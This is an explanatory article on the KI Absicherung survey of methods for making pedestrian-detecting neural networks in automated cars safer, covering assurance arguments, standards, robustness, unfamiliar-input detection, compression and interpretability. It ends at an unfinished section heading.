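# "Inspect, Understand, Overcome: A Survey of Practical Methods for AI Safety", the KI Absicherung survey of 2021

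## The survey and its use in the KI Absicherung project

In *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), Houben, Abrecht and colleagues survey methods for finding, measuring and reducing the weaknesses of deep neural networks in systems where an error can injure people. A deep neural network (DNN) is a many-layered mathematical function whose parameters are fitted to example data. The survey grew out of KI Absicherung (roughly "safeguarding AI"), a German research project on automated driving, which is also its main application. It reviews other people's work and comments on the gaps, but contains no new experiments.

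### Perception without a specification

An automated vehicle needs a description of its surroundings to decide how to move. The perception function is the software that produces this description from camera or other sensor data, and it increasingly relies on DNNs. In object detection, the network draws a labelled box around each object in an image and gives each box a confidence score. In semantic segmentation, it assigns a class such as road or person to every pixel.

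Engineers normally check safety-related vehicle software against written requirements. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, calls this verification. Validation checks whether the requirements are enough to make the vehicle safe. For example, an electric window's motor might be required to stop within a given time of meeting a given resistance, and a reviewer can trace that requirement to particular lines of code.

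Such tracing is not possible for a pedestrian detector. The requirement "detect pedestrians on the road" does not specify whether someone pushing a bicycle counts, how far away the person may be, or how much of the body a parked van may hide. Engineers can settle those points, but they cannot write down which combinations of pixel values make up a person, which is why they train a network. Houben and colleagues observe that machine learning is usually used for problems that cannot be formally specified, so testers struggle to find useful requirements, let alone properties they could prove.

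Reading the network does not help much either, because it is hard to tell what a single processing step contributes to the final result. Testing remains, but a network that recognises a person in one image may miss the same person after a small change to the image, so a passed test is weaker evidence about similar cases than it would be for conventional code. The training data in effect replace the specification, and they can never cover every situation on the road.

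An insufficiency is a weakness inherent in a trained network, such as overconfidence or sensitivity to noise. A safety concern is an insufficiency or related problem that makes it harder to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The abstract of the book version, *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2022), defines safety concerns more strictly, as properties that rule out deployment because no argument or experiment can help to assess the remaining risk. A safety mechanism is any feasible method that addresses one or more safety concerns, and a safety metric measures how well the mechanism works.

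All this work is meant to support a safety argument, or assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. According to *safety in ai systems*, an explainer from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, the argument's claims hold only under stated assumptions, and any claim that engineers do not break down into smaller ones needs evidence such as test results. For a car, the assumptions include the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. Most safety mechanisms target a single insufficiency, so Houben and colleagues expect that the argument for a complex system will often need a variety of them.

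### The project

KI Absicherung ran from July 2019 to June 2022 on a budget of 41 million euros, with 19.2 million from the federal economics ministry. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* lists 24 partners: four car makers, five suppliers, seven technology firms and eight research institutes. Volkswagen led the consortium. Fraunhofer IAIS, a public research institute for data analysis and AI, was deputy leader and scientific coordinator. Some accounts give 28 partners because they include four external ones, which Bär counts separately in *KI Absicherung*.

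According to *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), the partners worked on one test case, detecting pedestrians in single frames from a camera or a laser scanner (lidar). The project's overall method was risk-based. *An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (Mock, 2021) described it as a way to organise the interplay of specifications, training data, safety measures, metrics and risk analysis into one assurance case. Fraunhofer IAIS named an industry consensus on this method as the core result, and did not claim that the project had produced a detector approved for the road.

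### One survey, two versions

Forty-one authors from 16 organisations wrote the survey. Its nine method chapters cover datasets, robust training, adversarial attacks (deliberate manipulation of inputs), interpretability, uncertainty, aggregation of several outputs, verification, network architecture and compression. In the 2021 version, each of the 29 subsections carries its authors' names. An engineer at Volkswagen, for example, wrote the one on loss functions, and a researcher at the University of Wuppertal wrote the one on active learning. A typical subsection states a problem, describes each family of methods in a sentence or two, and closes with their limits and directions for research. A few, such as those on confidence calibration and quantization, end after the last method.

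The closing discussion lists five concerns: lack of generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. Plausibility, meaning whether an output makes sense given the system's other information about the scene, has no chapter of its own. The relevant material appears under aggregation (consistency between successive video frames) and verification (monitoring of a network's inputs and outputs).

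Houben prepared a first draft of the survey with many of the project partners. When Fingscheidt, a co-author at the Technical University of Braunschweig, saw it, he thought it "should not only be some project deliverable". The survey became Part I of *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving* (2022), which Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben edited, and the ministry paid for open access. Part II has 14 chapters of new research, some from outside the project.

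The book version drops the signatures and keeps the closing discussion almost word for word. It mainly adds links to the new chapters, which provide measurements that a literature review cannot. For instance, the chapter on datasets now refers to an experiment in which networks trained for the same task tended to fail on the same cases even when their training data were separate.

### From a method to a piece of evidence

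A published method can lower the error rate on a benchmark and still contribute nothing to a safety argument, because the argument concerns a specific network, vehicle and set of roads. The book's chapter on safety assurance describes how to use published methods in such an argument.

The chapter starts from two safety standards. Under ISO 26262, engineers give each safety goal a risk level from A to D and apply development methods to match, rather than using numerical failure rates for software. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but do not perform well enough, and it requires quantitative acceptance criteria. A pedestrian detector falls under ISO 21448 because it is certain to make some errors. The chapter therefore proposes a contract for each network that states what the network guarantees and under what assumptions about its surroundings, such as a known camera quality and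 a later component that compares the detections with radar and lidar.

One of the chapter's sample criteria uses the remaining accuracy rate, the share of inputs on which the network gives a correct detection with a confidence above a threshold such as 70 per cent. The criterion requires a rate of at least 95 per cent, with the residual errors spread equally across all scenarios rather than clustered in, for example, night scenes. The 95 per cent figure depends on how many of the remaining misses the later component can catch, so it has no meaning for the network alone.

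To produce the evidence, the chapter proposes "evidence workstreams", in which four roles work together. The method developer implements a measure against an insufficiency, specifies the data it needs and defines metrics for it. The data engineer builds and manages the datasets and analyses what they cover. The test engineer writes the test specifications. The safety engineer judges whether the measure and its test results are valid and turns them into evidence. The work goes through these steps:

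1. Method developers and safety engineers keep a catalogue of possible measures and rank them for each insufficiency.
2. The test engineer designs a test of the chosen measure's effectiveness, using metrics that the method developer and the safety engineer have agreed.
3. The data engineer checks whether the data can support a statistically significant result.
4. The method developer implements the measure and runs the test.
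5. If the measure proves effective, it enters the system and the safety engineer adds the results to the assurance case. If it does not, the team combines or tunes measures and tests again, or takes another one from the catalogue.

Repeated failure can also send the team back to change the safety requirements or add a component to the vehicle.

The evidence itself falls into four categories.

| Category | What it concerns | Example |
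|---|---|---|
| Residual failure rates | How often the network still errs | The rate of missed pedestrians on a test set of known coverage |
| Insufficiencies | Whether a particular weakness is present | Performance on images with added rain, noise or blur |
| Design-time controls | Whether a step during development helped | An interactive analysis that raised the suspicion of poor cyclist detection |
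| Operation-time controls | Whether a safeguard works while the car is driving | A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs |

Failure rates would be enough for a simple system, but for a DNN no feasible test set is large enough to give a statistically reliable estimate over every scene the car might meet. The other three categories of evidence serve to justify extending the measured rate to untested scenes. This evidence is softer, especially for design-time controls, where engineers often cannot measure a direct effect on performance and instead argue qualitatively that the control was sensible and that they applied it rigorously.

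A monitor for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, illustrates the process. The insufficiency is that nobody knows how the network will behave on such inputs. The engineers therefore derive a requirement that the vehicle notice when it leaves its ODD. The catalogue might list a comparison of the car's position with a map, a rain sensor, and a statistical detector that works on the images. If the team picks the image detector, the method developer asks for sets of familiar and unfamiliar images and proposes to measure how well the detector's score separates them. The data engineer checks that both sets are large and varied enough. The test engineer sets the test conditions, the method developer runs the test, and the safety engineer records the result as operation-time evidence.

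The chapter requires two things in that file: a test report on the separation and a demonstration that the data behind the detector were sufficient. The second is harder because the detector exists to catch situations that its makers did not foresee. If the separation proves too weak, the team might add the rain sensor and repeat the test. The chapter gives no measured result for such a monitor, so the example shows a procedure but not how much it improves safety. The chapter concludes that a convincing assurance case is possible, but only if the designers acknowledge the network's insufficiencies and can determine the residual failures with enough confidence, and only once someone has defined an acceptable residual risk. Defining that risk remains an open problem.

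The documented connection between the survey and the catalogue in step 1 is loose. In the front matter of the book Fingscheidt and colleagues edited, the project's leaders wrote that its topics overlap largely with subproject three, the part of KI Absicherung that developed methods and measures against insufficiencies. In the Lamarr Institute's *The path to secure AI*, Houben and Mock present the survey as a summary of current research that came out of the collaboration. These statements support treating the survey as background to the choice of measures, but they are not evidence that engineers compiled their catalogue from it.

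### How good a survey it is

The survey's first strength is its breadth. A safety engineer who doesn't know Bayesian neural networks and a machine-learning researcher who doesn't know ISO 26262 can both find a place to start. Its second strength is candour. In at least six of the 29 subsections, on topics as different as outlier detection and pruning, Houben and colleagues complain that researchers had tried the methods mainly on image classification, where the network assigns one label to a whole picture, and had hardly tested them on the detection and segmentation tasks that a car depends on. They are blunter in the discussion, where they write that the reviewed methods alone will not make a machine-learning system safe, and nor will future extensions of them.

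The survey is less helpful to a reader who has to choose a method. It does not rank the methods or put them through a common test, and its introduction does not describe how the literature was selected. Some of this reflects the state of research in 2021. According to the subsection on loss functions, defences were difficult to compare because different groups tested them on different attacks and settings. A ranking based on such results would have been worth little.

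The lack of a table matching methods to safety concerns is harder to excuse, since making one needed no new experiments. An engineer worried about overconfidence has to collect the relevant methods from the chapters on datasets, uncertainty and aggregation. The introduction also defines safety metrics as measures of a mechanism's effectiveness, but the survey does not pair each mechanism with a metric.

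Two subsections have only a weak link to safety. One covers hyperparameter optimisation, the automatic tuning of training settings such as the learning rate, and the other covers neural architecture search, in which a program looks for a good network design. Both discuss accuracy and the amount of computation required, but link neither to a hazard. The survey justifies its chapters on architecture and compression on the grounds that a car needs decisions in near real time. That is a fair reason to care about speed, but it does not make every technique for improving a network a safety mechanism, and these two are hard to count as safety mechanisms under the survey's own definition.

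Schwalbe, a co-author of the survey, later gave an overview talk that addresses part of this. It begins with a list of safety concerns, including several about data that the survey barely covers, such as wrong labels and poor separation of training and test data. It then classifies methods by the concern they address, what they change, and when in the life cycle engineers apply them. It also sets conditions for accepting a method's output as evidence: the method must measure what the claim requires, have a record of working, and be correctly applied. The talk is a good starting point for an engineer writing an assurance case. But its slides mostly just name the methods, and the survey is a much better source on how they work and where they fail.

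### ISO/PAS 8800 and Safe AI Engineering

When the project ended, Fraunhofer IAIS announced that the results would go to ASAM, a body for automotive development and testing standards, and into the work on ISO/PAS 8800. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It applies to safety-related AI systems in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It is unclear how much of KI Absicherung's work reached the published text, though the approach is recognisably similar. In its abstract of the draft, ISO listed the derivation of safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, architectural measures against failures, verification and validation, and the evidence needed for an assurance argument.

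ISO/PAS 8800 works alongside the older standards. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 are enough for a network that estimates a battery's charge, because the system has no complex sensors. A camera-based pedestrian detector also needs ISO 21448. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) summarises the inputs to the AI system's requirements, including safety requirements allocated from the level above, a definition of the input space, safety analyses, and insufficiencies found during operation. ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on machine learning but, as ISO notes, does not go into the details of specific methods such as DNNs. A manufacturer must therefore still choose the safety mechanisms and show that they work, and a survey of methods remains useful for making that choice.

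According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. Nobody has done this for level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a human must take over on request. The book's contracts were meant to provide this breakdown. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for large language models built into vehicles. In February 2026 ISO moved ISO/PAS 8800 to stage 90.92, its code for a document due for revision.

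Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes a successor project of the same name that builds on KI Absicherung. The project runs from March 2025 to February 2028, with 24 partners and a budget of 34.5 million euros. It still focuses on pedestrian detection, in three use cases of increasing complexity, and extends the safety argument from development to monitoring on the road. The standards it applies now include ISO/PAS 8800. Fraunhofer IKS is again writing safety requirements as design contracts, and now aims to quantify how far a system fulfils them. New partners include TÜV AI.Lab, from the technical inspection sector, and the German Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute.

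## Methods for training data and robustness

The survey's method chapters start with the training data, which in effect serve as the network's specification.

### Domain shift

In one common definition, a domain is an input space, such as all images of a given size, together with a probability distribution that describes how often each kind of image occurs. Machine learning normally assumes that the training images and the images a model receives in use come from the same distribution. A change of weather, camera or country breaks this assumption, and earlier test results may no longer hold.

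Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in dry daylight and 20 per cent on rainy nights. If 5 per cent of the pedestrians in the test data appear on rainy nights and the rest in dry daylight, the measured miss rate is just under 2 per cent. In a region where 40 per cent appear on rainy nights, the same detector misses 8.6 per cent. Engineers could predict that figure by reweighting the two rates, but they could not do the same for snow if the data contained none.

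Domain adaptation assumes that some data from the new domain is available, with or without labels. For example, a manufacturer entering a new country can first record the roads there and adapt the network to the recordings. Domain generalization assumes no such data and tries to make the network insensitive to the change in advance. One method changes the style of the training images so that texture and colour become unreliable cues. Another trains the network against a discriminator, a second network that learns to identify an image's domain from the first network's internal features. The first network must learn features that are useful for its task but don't let the discriminator identify the domain.

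Houben and colleagues note that most generalization methods require changes to the model, the data or the training procedure, which limits their practical use. These methods are also awkward to use as safety evidence, because engineers can only test them on domains they have thought of.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs needs a score that separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The network's own confidence is unreliable for this because networks often assign high confidence to images unlike anything in their training data.

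Some methods correct a classifier's confidence after training. The classifier's last step, the softmax function, converts class scores into probabilities that sum to one. ODIN, a well-known method of this kind, divides the scores by a constant before this step and slightly alters the input in the direction that raises the confidence. These changes are meant to widen the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar inputs without retraining.

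Other methods train the network on additional outlier images and penalise confident predictions on them. Their weakness is that the chosen outliers may not resemble what the car later encounters.

Reconstruction methods can detect outliers without training on examples of them. A generative model learns to reconstruct familiar images, and a large error in reconstructing a new image suggests that the image is unfamiliar. In a busy street scene, though, it is hard to tell which differences between the original and the reconstruction matter.

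### An experiment on unknown objects

In 2021 Houben and colleagues found only a few studies of OOD detection for semantic segmentation. Chan, Uhlemeyer, Rottmann and Gottschalk help to fill this gap with a chapter in the book edited by Fingscheidt and colleagues. They compared methods on DeepLabV3+, a widely used segmentation network, after training on Cityscapes street scenes. The test images showed objects on the road that were outside the Cityscapes classes, with 1,043 images from a filtered version of LostAndFound and 327 from RoadObstacle21.

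Their preferred method uses outlier images from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. On Cityscapes images, training reduces the usual classification error. On COCO images, it pushes the class probabilities towards being equal. The anomaly score of a pixel is then its normalised entropy,

E = −(1 / log S) · Σ pₛ log pₛ,

where S is the number of classes and pₛ the probability of class s. The score is 0 if one class has all the probability and 1 if all classes are equally likely.

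In the table, precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. The false-alarm rate is the percentage of ordinary road pixels that a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of anomalous pixels.

| Method | LostAndFound: precision | LostAndFound: false alarms | RoadObstacle21: precision | RoadObstacle21: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 30.1 | 33.2 | 10.0 | 17.9 |
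| ODIN | 52.9 | 30.0 | 11.9 | 16.4 |
| Density of learned features | 61.7 | 10.4 | 0.8 | 46.4 |
| Extra class for unknown objects | 4.8 | 47.0 | 10.4 | 41.5 |
| Reconstruction | 42.7 | 17.4 | 37.5 | 4.7 |
| Reconstruction with uncertainty (SynBoost) | 81.7 | 4.6 | 71.3 | 3.2 |
| Entropy training | 77.9 | 9.7 | 76.0 | 1.3 |

The most instructive result is the density method's drop from 61.7 to 0.8. The method flags features that were rare in training, and RoadObstacle21 contains many road surfaces that Cityscapes lacks. Chan and colleagues suspect that such methods respond to the domain shift instead of the object. A car with such a monitor might raise false alarms on unfamiliar road surfaces.

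The extra-class method used the unlabelled regions of Cityscapes for training and performed very badly. Chan and colleagues conclude that COCO is a better stand-in for unknown objects than those regions. That is plausible, but the two methods also train the network to produce different outputs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the images.

Because a car cannot brake for every flagged patch of road, Chan and colleagues added a meta classifier, a small second model that examines each flagged segment and discards probable false alarms. At the most sensitive threshold they tried on LostAndFound, it cut false alarms from 8,068 to 290 but raised the number of missed objects from 191 to 308. The test contained about 1,670 objects, calculated from the published scores, so the share missed rose from about 11 to 18 per cent. Whether the drop in false alarms justifies the extra misses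 depends on what the car's other sensors detect.

The survey also describes an attempt to teach a network a new class without labels. The researchers trained the network on Cityscapes with all humans left out, then used a meta model to find segments the network had probably misclassified. An image classifier turned each segment into a list of features, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar segments. One dense cluster of 91 segments from 76 images consisted of people, and the researchers used it as training data for the new class.

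The retrained network reached an intersection over union (IoU) of 41.4 per cent for humans. IoU is the area shared by the prediction and the true region, divided by the area they cover together. The average IoU over the old classes fell only from 68.6 to 68.2 per cent, although trains fell from 70.4 to 62.1. A score of 41 per cent is far too low for protecting pedestrians, but engineers could use the procedure to find out which class their data lack. The procedure starts from segments the network has labelled as some object, so it cannot find an obstacle labelled as road. In one test image, it would have missed a dog that the entropy score picked out completely.

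### Progress since the survey

Segmentation of unknown objects has since become an established field. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes a significant body of research on camera images, and *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) analyses five image datasets for the task. Scores have also risen sharply on the benchmark that includes RoadObstacle21. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) lists a best precision of 95.3 on the obstacle track, with a false-alarm rate of 0.07 per cent, compared with 76.0 and 1.3 per cent for Chan and colleagues.

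Mu and colleagues argue that these detectors rely too heavily on unusual texture. A traffic cone is a familiar object with the same texture at the roadside and in the lane, but in the lane it is a hazard. They therefore cut familiar objects out of Cityscapes images and pasted them onto the road to create more than 6,000 training images. Their detector achieved the best precision on the benchmark's general anomaly track, at 96.6. On a different test with many very small obstacles, it reached only 77.8, against 93.6 for the best competitor. They attribute the gap to the detector's reliance on the layout of the scene.

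Progress in object detection is harder to judge because the standard benchmark has serious flaws, as Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) showed in *FindMeIfYouCan*. The benchmark runs a detector on images that should contain none of its known classes, then measures how well a score identifies the resulting boxes as wrong. If the detector draws no box around an unknown object, the object does not count. A detector trained on driving scenes drew no boxes on 59 per cent of the images in one test set. Some images also contained people, one of the known classes.

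Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images and added measures that count missed objects. Unknown objects that resembled a known class were easier to locate, but detectors more often misclassified them as that class. The older benchmark scores are weak evidence for a project like KI Absicherung, because a detector could score well while missing most of the unknown objects.

### Choosing and altering training images

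Labelling street scenes is slow and expensive, so active learning is meant to select the images whose labels would improve the network most. Engineers train a network on a small labelled set, run it on unlabelled images and rank these by the network's uncertainty. People label the images with the highest uncertainty, and the engineers retrain the network and repeat the process. In a variant called query by committee, several networks process each image, and people label those on which the networks disagree. For segmentation, one method selects sections of 128 by 128 pixels for labelling instead of whole images, weighing the uncertainty of each section against the estimated cost of labelling it.

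Houben and colleagues caution that most studies were academic and that nobody had established whether human labellers can work well with such requests. The loop can also miss some errors, because an image in which the network confidently classifies an obstacle as road will rank low and may never reach a labeller.

Augmentation makes more training data from labelled images. Engineers flip, crop or rotate the images, change their colours, or erase random patches to imitate objects that hide one another. They can also generate synthetic images, for example of rare classes. These methods widen the training distribution, but only in ways that someone has thought of or that a generative model has learned from existing data.

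### Disturbances and deliberate attacks

Corruption robustness means maintaining performance under ordinary disturbances such as rain, blur and sensor noise. Adversarial robustness means withstanding changes calculated to cause an error. Houben and colleagues call corruption robustness highly safety-relevant and suggest that adversarial robustness may be more of a security issue. The distinction matters for testing because a network that copes well with random noise can still fail under a calculated change of the same size.

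A linear classifier shows why, because it multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. For example, an image might have 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and every weight might be either +0.01 or −0.01. Raising each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and lowering the others by 0.02 changes each pixel by about 5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. Each change raises the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but all 10,000 together raise it by 2.

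If the classifier uses the standard logistic function, a drop in the score from 1 to −1 lowers the probability of "person" from 73 to 27 per cent. If the signs were random, most of the shifts would cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.02, a hundredth of that drop. A DNN is nonlinear but often behaves almost linearly for small changes. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack, uses the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient gives the effect of each pixel on the network's error.

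Stability training defends against ordinary image corruption by adding a penalty to the training loss that grows with the difference between the network's outputs for a clean image and a disturbed copy. According to Houben and colleagues, it does not scale to many kinds of disturbance at once, and the alternatives based on heavy augmentation can require a lot of computation. They also warn that the standard test sets may include disturbances that are irrelevant to driving and omit some relevant ones.

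At each step of adversarial training, the program searches for a small change to the current images that raises the network's error, then trains the network on the changed versions. Houben and colleagues regard this as one of the most effective defences against adversarial attacks, but a slow one. A search with ten iterations adds ten passes through the network to each training step, so training takes roughly eleven times as long.

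Many less compute-intensive defences process the image before it reaches the network, in a way that hides the gradient or makes it useless to an attacker. This is called gradient masking, and the survey cites work by Athalye and colleagues showing that it is not enough for a reliable defence. The network's errors remain, and an attacker can look for them on a substitute network with a usable gradient, because adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. Houben and colleagues would prefer defences that work with any network, but most of those available in 2021 relied on gradient masking.

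A physical attack changes an object in the scene, so it has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. The survey described this research as just starting and noted that most studies attacked a single component. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Known attacks always worked against some functions of some systems, but the overall success rate was much lower than academic results had suggested. This is probably in part because commercial systems commonly keep detected signs in memory, so a single correct detection may defeat an attempt to hide a sign. Results for an isolated network can therefore overstate the danger to a vehicle, but the attacks that always worked show that commercial systems are not safe by default.

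### Smaller networks

A network also has to fit on a car's computer. Pruning removes parts that contribute little. Removing single weights shrinks the stored file, but it speeds up the computation only on hardware that can skip the zeros. Removing whole filters or layers makes the network itself smaller.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Eight bits give 256 levels, so weights between −0.51 and 0.51 lie on a grid with steps of 0.004, and rounding changes a weight by at most 0.002. A single outlier of 5.1 would widen the steps to 0.022, so some methods clip extreme values before quantizing.

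Deep compression, which combines pruning and quantization, shrank the image classifier AlexNet 35-fold and VGG-16 49-fold without loss of accuracy. Houben and colleagues point out that these early networks had far more parameters than they needed. The method shrank SqueezeNet, a compact design, only about 10-fold.

Accuracy on clean images is also an incomplete test. The survey cites evidence that naive compression makes image classifiers less robust to attacks. In another chapter of the book, Varghese, Hümmer and colleagues studied ordinary image corruption instead of attacks, again with DeepLabv3+ on Cityscapes. Their method gradually prunes the network and simulates 8-bit rounding while training it on mixtures of corrupted images. It also penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and corrupted versions of an image, much as stability training does.

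The table gives the mean IoU on clean images and its average under seven kinds of noise and blur at several strengths. The compressed networks have lost 30 per cent of their prunable weights.

| Training | Clean images (%) | Corrupted images (%) | Size (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 69.8 | 44.0 | 237 |
| Robust training without compression | 69.5 | 56.1 | 237 |
| Compression only | 62.6 | 35.8 | 52 |
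| Robust training, then compression | 64.3 | 37.1 | 52 |
| Pruning, then robust training, then quantization | 64.8 | 43.4 | 52 |
| Joint method | 68.1 | 52.5 | 52 |

Compression alone lowered the score on corrupted images by about 8 points. Robust training beforehand hardly helped, probably because the retraining after pruning used only the ordinary loss and undid the gain. Testing robustness only before compression would therefore be misleading about the version that runs in the car. The joint method kept most of the benefit, though it fell 3.6 points short of the uncompressed robust network. On a synthetic dataset from KI Absicherung, it raised the score under corruption from 54.4 to 63.8 per cent, while the score on clean images fell from 77.6 to 76.2.

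Varghese and colleagues stress that the network was not trained on the test corruptions. But it was trained on Gaussian blur, which is related to the four blurs in the test, and the test included no rain, fog or snow. Most of the reduction in size probably came from quantization, since going from 32 to 8 bits would by itself shrink the file to about 59 MB. In a separate comparison, quantization cut the computing time on a server processor from 5.23 to 2.66 seconds, which is still much too slow for driving, so any claim that the network can run in real time depends on measurements on the car's own hardware.

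## Methods for interpretability and uncertainty

Robust training and better data are meant to make a network err less often. Interpretability methods help engineers who write a safety argument understand why it still errs, and uncertainty methods help warn the car that a particular output may be wrong.

### Which pixels mattered

Pixel attribution takes an image, a trained network and one of the network's predictions. It produces a heat map that brightly marks the areas of the image that contributed most to the prediction.

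Gradient-based methods calculate how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. They are fast because they take little more than one backward pass through the network. Perturbation-based methods hide or alter part of the image and run the network again. If hiding a pedestrian's head lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.85 and hiding the legs lowers it to 0.30, the legs mattered more. Houben and colleagues consider perturbation-based methods much easier to interpret, but trying 200 patches takes 200 extra passes per image.

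An attribution heat map shows which regions of an image influenced a network's output, but not why they did. In the survey's example, a network classifies a person as asleep. The heat map can highlight the eyes, but it cannot show that they matter because they are closed.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows what the correct heat map would look like. People disagree about what makes a good explanation, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. Some check whether a method satisfies a list of desirable properties. Others delete the pixels that the method ranks highest and measure how far the network's accuracy falls, assuming that a better ranking causes a larger fall. But images with missing pixels are unfamiliar to the network, so part of the fall may have little to do with the importance of the deleted pixels.

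If the attribution map for a missed pedestrian highlights a shop sign, the network may have learned a false cue, or the attribution method may be poor. With gradient-based methods, it is hard to tell which. Such a map can suggest what to test next, but it is weak evidence in an assurance case.

### Concepts and simpler models

An intermediate layer of a network turns each image into a list of numbers, called activations. To find a concept vector for "leg", engineers run images with and without legs through the network and fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Engineers can then measure how far a new image's activations lie in that direction.

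A high value shows that the layer carries information about legs, though later layers may not use it. The method is also limited to concepts for which someone has collected examples. Other methods try to separate the factors in the data without labels, but Houben and colleagues found conflicting results on whether this works.

An experiment in the book edited by Fingscheidt and colleagues shows how concepts can expose a weakness in a network. Rombach, Esser and colleagues replaced one factor at a time in images of faces, such as age, hair colour or glasses, with the same factor from another face. They then measured how far each change moved the representation in FaceNet, a face-recognition network. Changes to glasses and gender moved it particularly far, which suggests that the network may fail to recognise people who have put on glasses. Engineers could test this directly on photographs.

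A proxy is a simpler model that imitates the network. LIME, a widely used method, builds a proxy for one image at a time. It divides the image into patches, makes many copies with different patches hidden, and records the network's score for each copy. To predict the score from the visible patches, it then fits a linear model, whose weights serve as the explanation.

Other proxies are decision trees or sets of rules, some of which aim to describe the network's behaviour on all inputs. A rule such as "eyes closed, therefore asleep" only works if the pixels have already been converted into features such as "eyes" and "closed", which are rarely available for camera images.

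Proxies can also fail to reproduce a network's rare errors. If a proxy agrees with the network on 98 of 100 images and the network misses a pedestrian only in the other two, the proxy reproduces neither miss. Imitating the network more closely usually takes more rules, which make the proxy harder to understand.

### The cyclist case

In visual analytics, software computes and plots summaries of the data, and a person picks out what looks odd and queries the data again. In the book's chapter on safety assurance, Burton, Hellert and colleagues applied this to a segmentation network for pedestrians. Their tool tabulated the size, position and detection quality of each pedestrian, along with image properties such as brightness.

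An interactive tool plotted each pedestrian's height in pixels against the intersection over union (IoU) of the network's prediction. Taller figures generally scored higher, but some scored poorly. When an analyst drew a box around those points, the tool displayed the images behind them, some of which showed people riding bicycles.

This gave the team the hypothesis that the network detects cyclists badly, but did not prove it, because the selection contained only poor detections. Finding 10 cyclists among 30 poorly detected figures would mean little if 300 of 900 well-detected figures were also cyclists. The labels could also be the cause, since inconsistent labeling of where the rider ends and the bicycle begins can lower the IoU. A proper test would compare cyclists with walkers of similar size and visibility, on images not used to form the hypothesis. Burton and colleagues do not report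 such a test.

The case is still a good argument for the method, because an average IoU over the whole test set would not have revealed the group, and an engineer who had not thought of cyclists would not have computed their score separately.

### Interpretability built into a pedestrian detector

In *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Patrick Feifel, a co-author of the survey, examined whether interpretability makes pedestrian detection safer. Feifel changed the detector itself instead of explaining it afterwards. An early version grouped pedestrians around four prototypes that the network learned without labels. It performed well, but a person could hardly tell what distinguished the groups.

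The later version uses the concepts head, torso, arm and leg, which have known meanings. The network draws boxes and also assigns pixels to body parts by comparing the pixels' internal features with a learned vector for each part. Training makes the features of each part more similar to one another and less similar to those of other parts and the background.

Feifel compared this detector with one that also segments body parts but has no concept vectors. The table gives the share of clearly visible pedestrians that each missed on synthetic images. False positives include ghost detections, which are boxes drawn where there is no pedestrian, as well as badly placed or badly sized boxes.

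| Permitted errors per image | Pedestrians | Without concept vectors (%) | With concept vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ghost detections | Foreground | 2.26 | 2.06 |
| 0.1 ghost detections | Background | 1.14 | 1.33 |
| 1 false positive | Foreground | 1.73 | 1.92 |
| 1 false positive | Background | 0.90 | 1.38 |

The concept-based detector did better in only one of the four comparisons. In that comparison, it missed 43 of the 2,083 clearly visible pedestrians in the foreground, while the other detector missed 47. In the corresponding comparison, it missed 40 and the other detector missed 36. Differences of four people are too small to show that either detector is safer.

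The results for domain shift are more encouraging. After training only on synthetic images, the concept-based detector achieved a body-part IoU of 60.1 per cent on clearly visible foreground pedestrians in real street scenes, compared with 47.9 per cent for the other detector. Its miss rate, averaged over several permitted rates of ghost detections, was 10.0 per cent, compared with 11.7 per cent. Further training on unlabelled real images lowered its miss rate to 3.1 per cent, but a conventional detector trained on labelled real images had a miss rate of only 0.2 per cent.

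Feifel also treats the clear separation of body parts in the network's features as evidence for a safety argument. The separation does show that the training had its intended effect on the features, but it would be stronger evidence of safety if poor separation also predicted which pedestrians the detector misses.

The wider field has also not settled whether understanding a model makes it safer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take up this question in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, mainly language models. They consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss, and they list false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding as a risk.

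### Data noise and model ignorance

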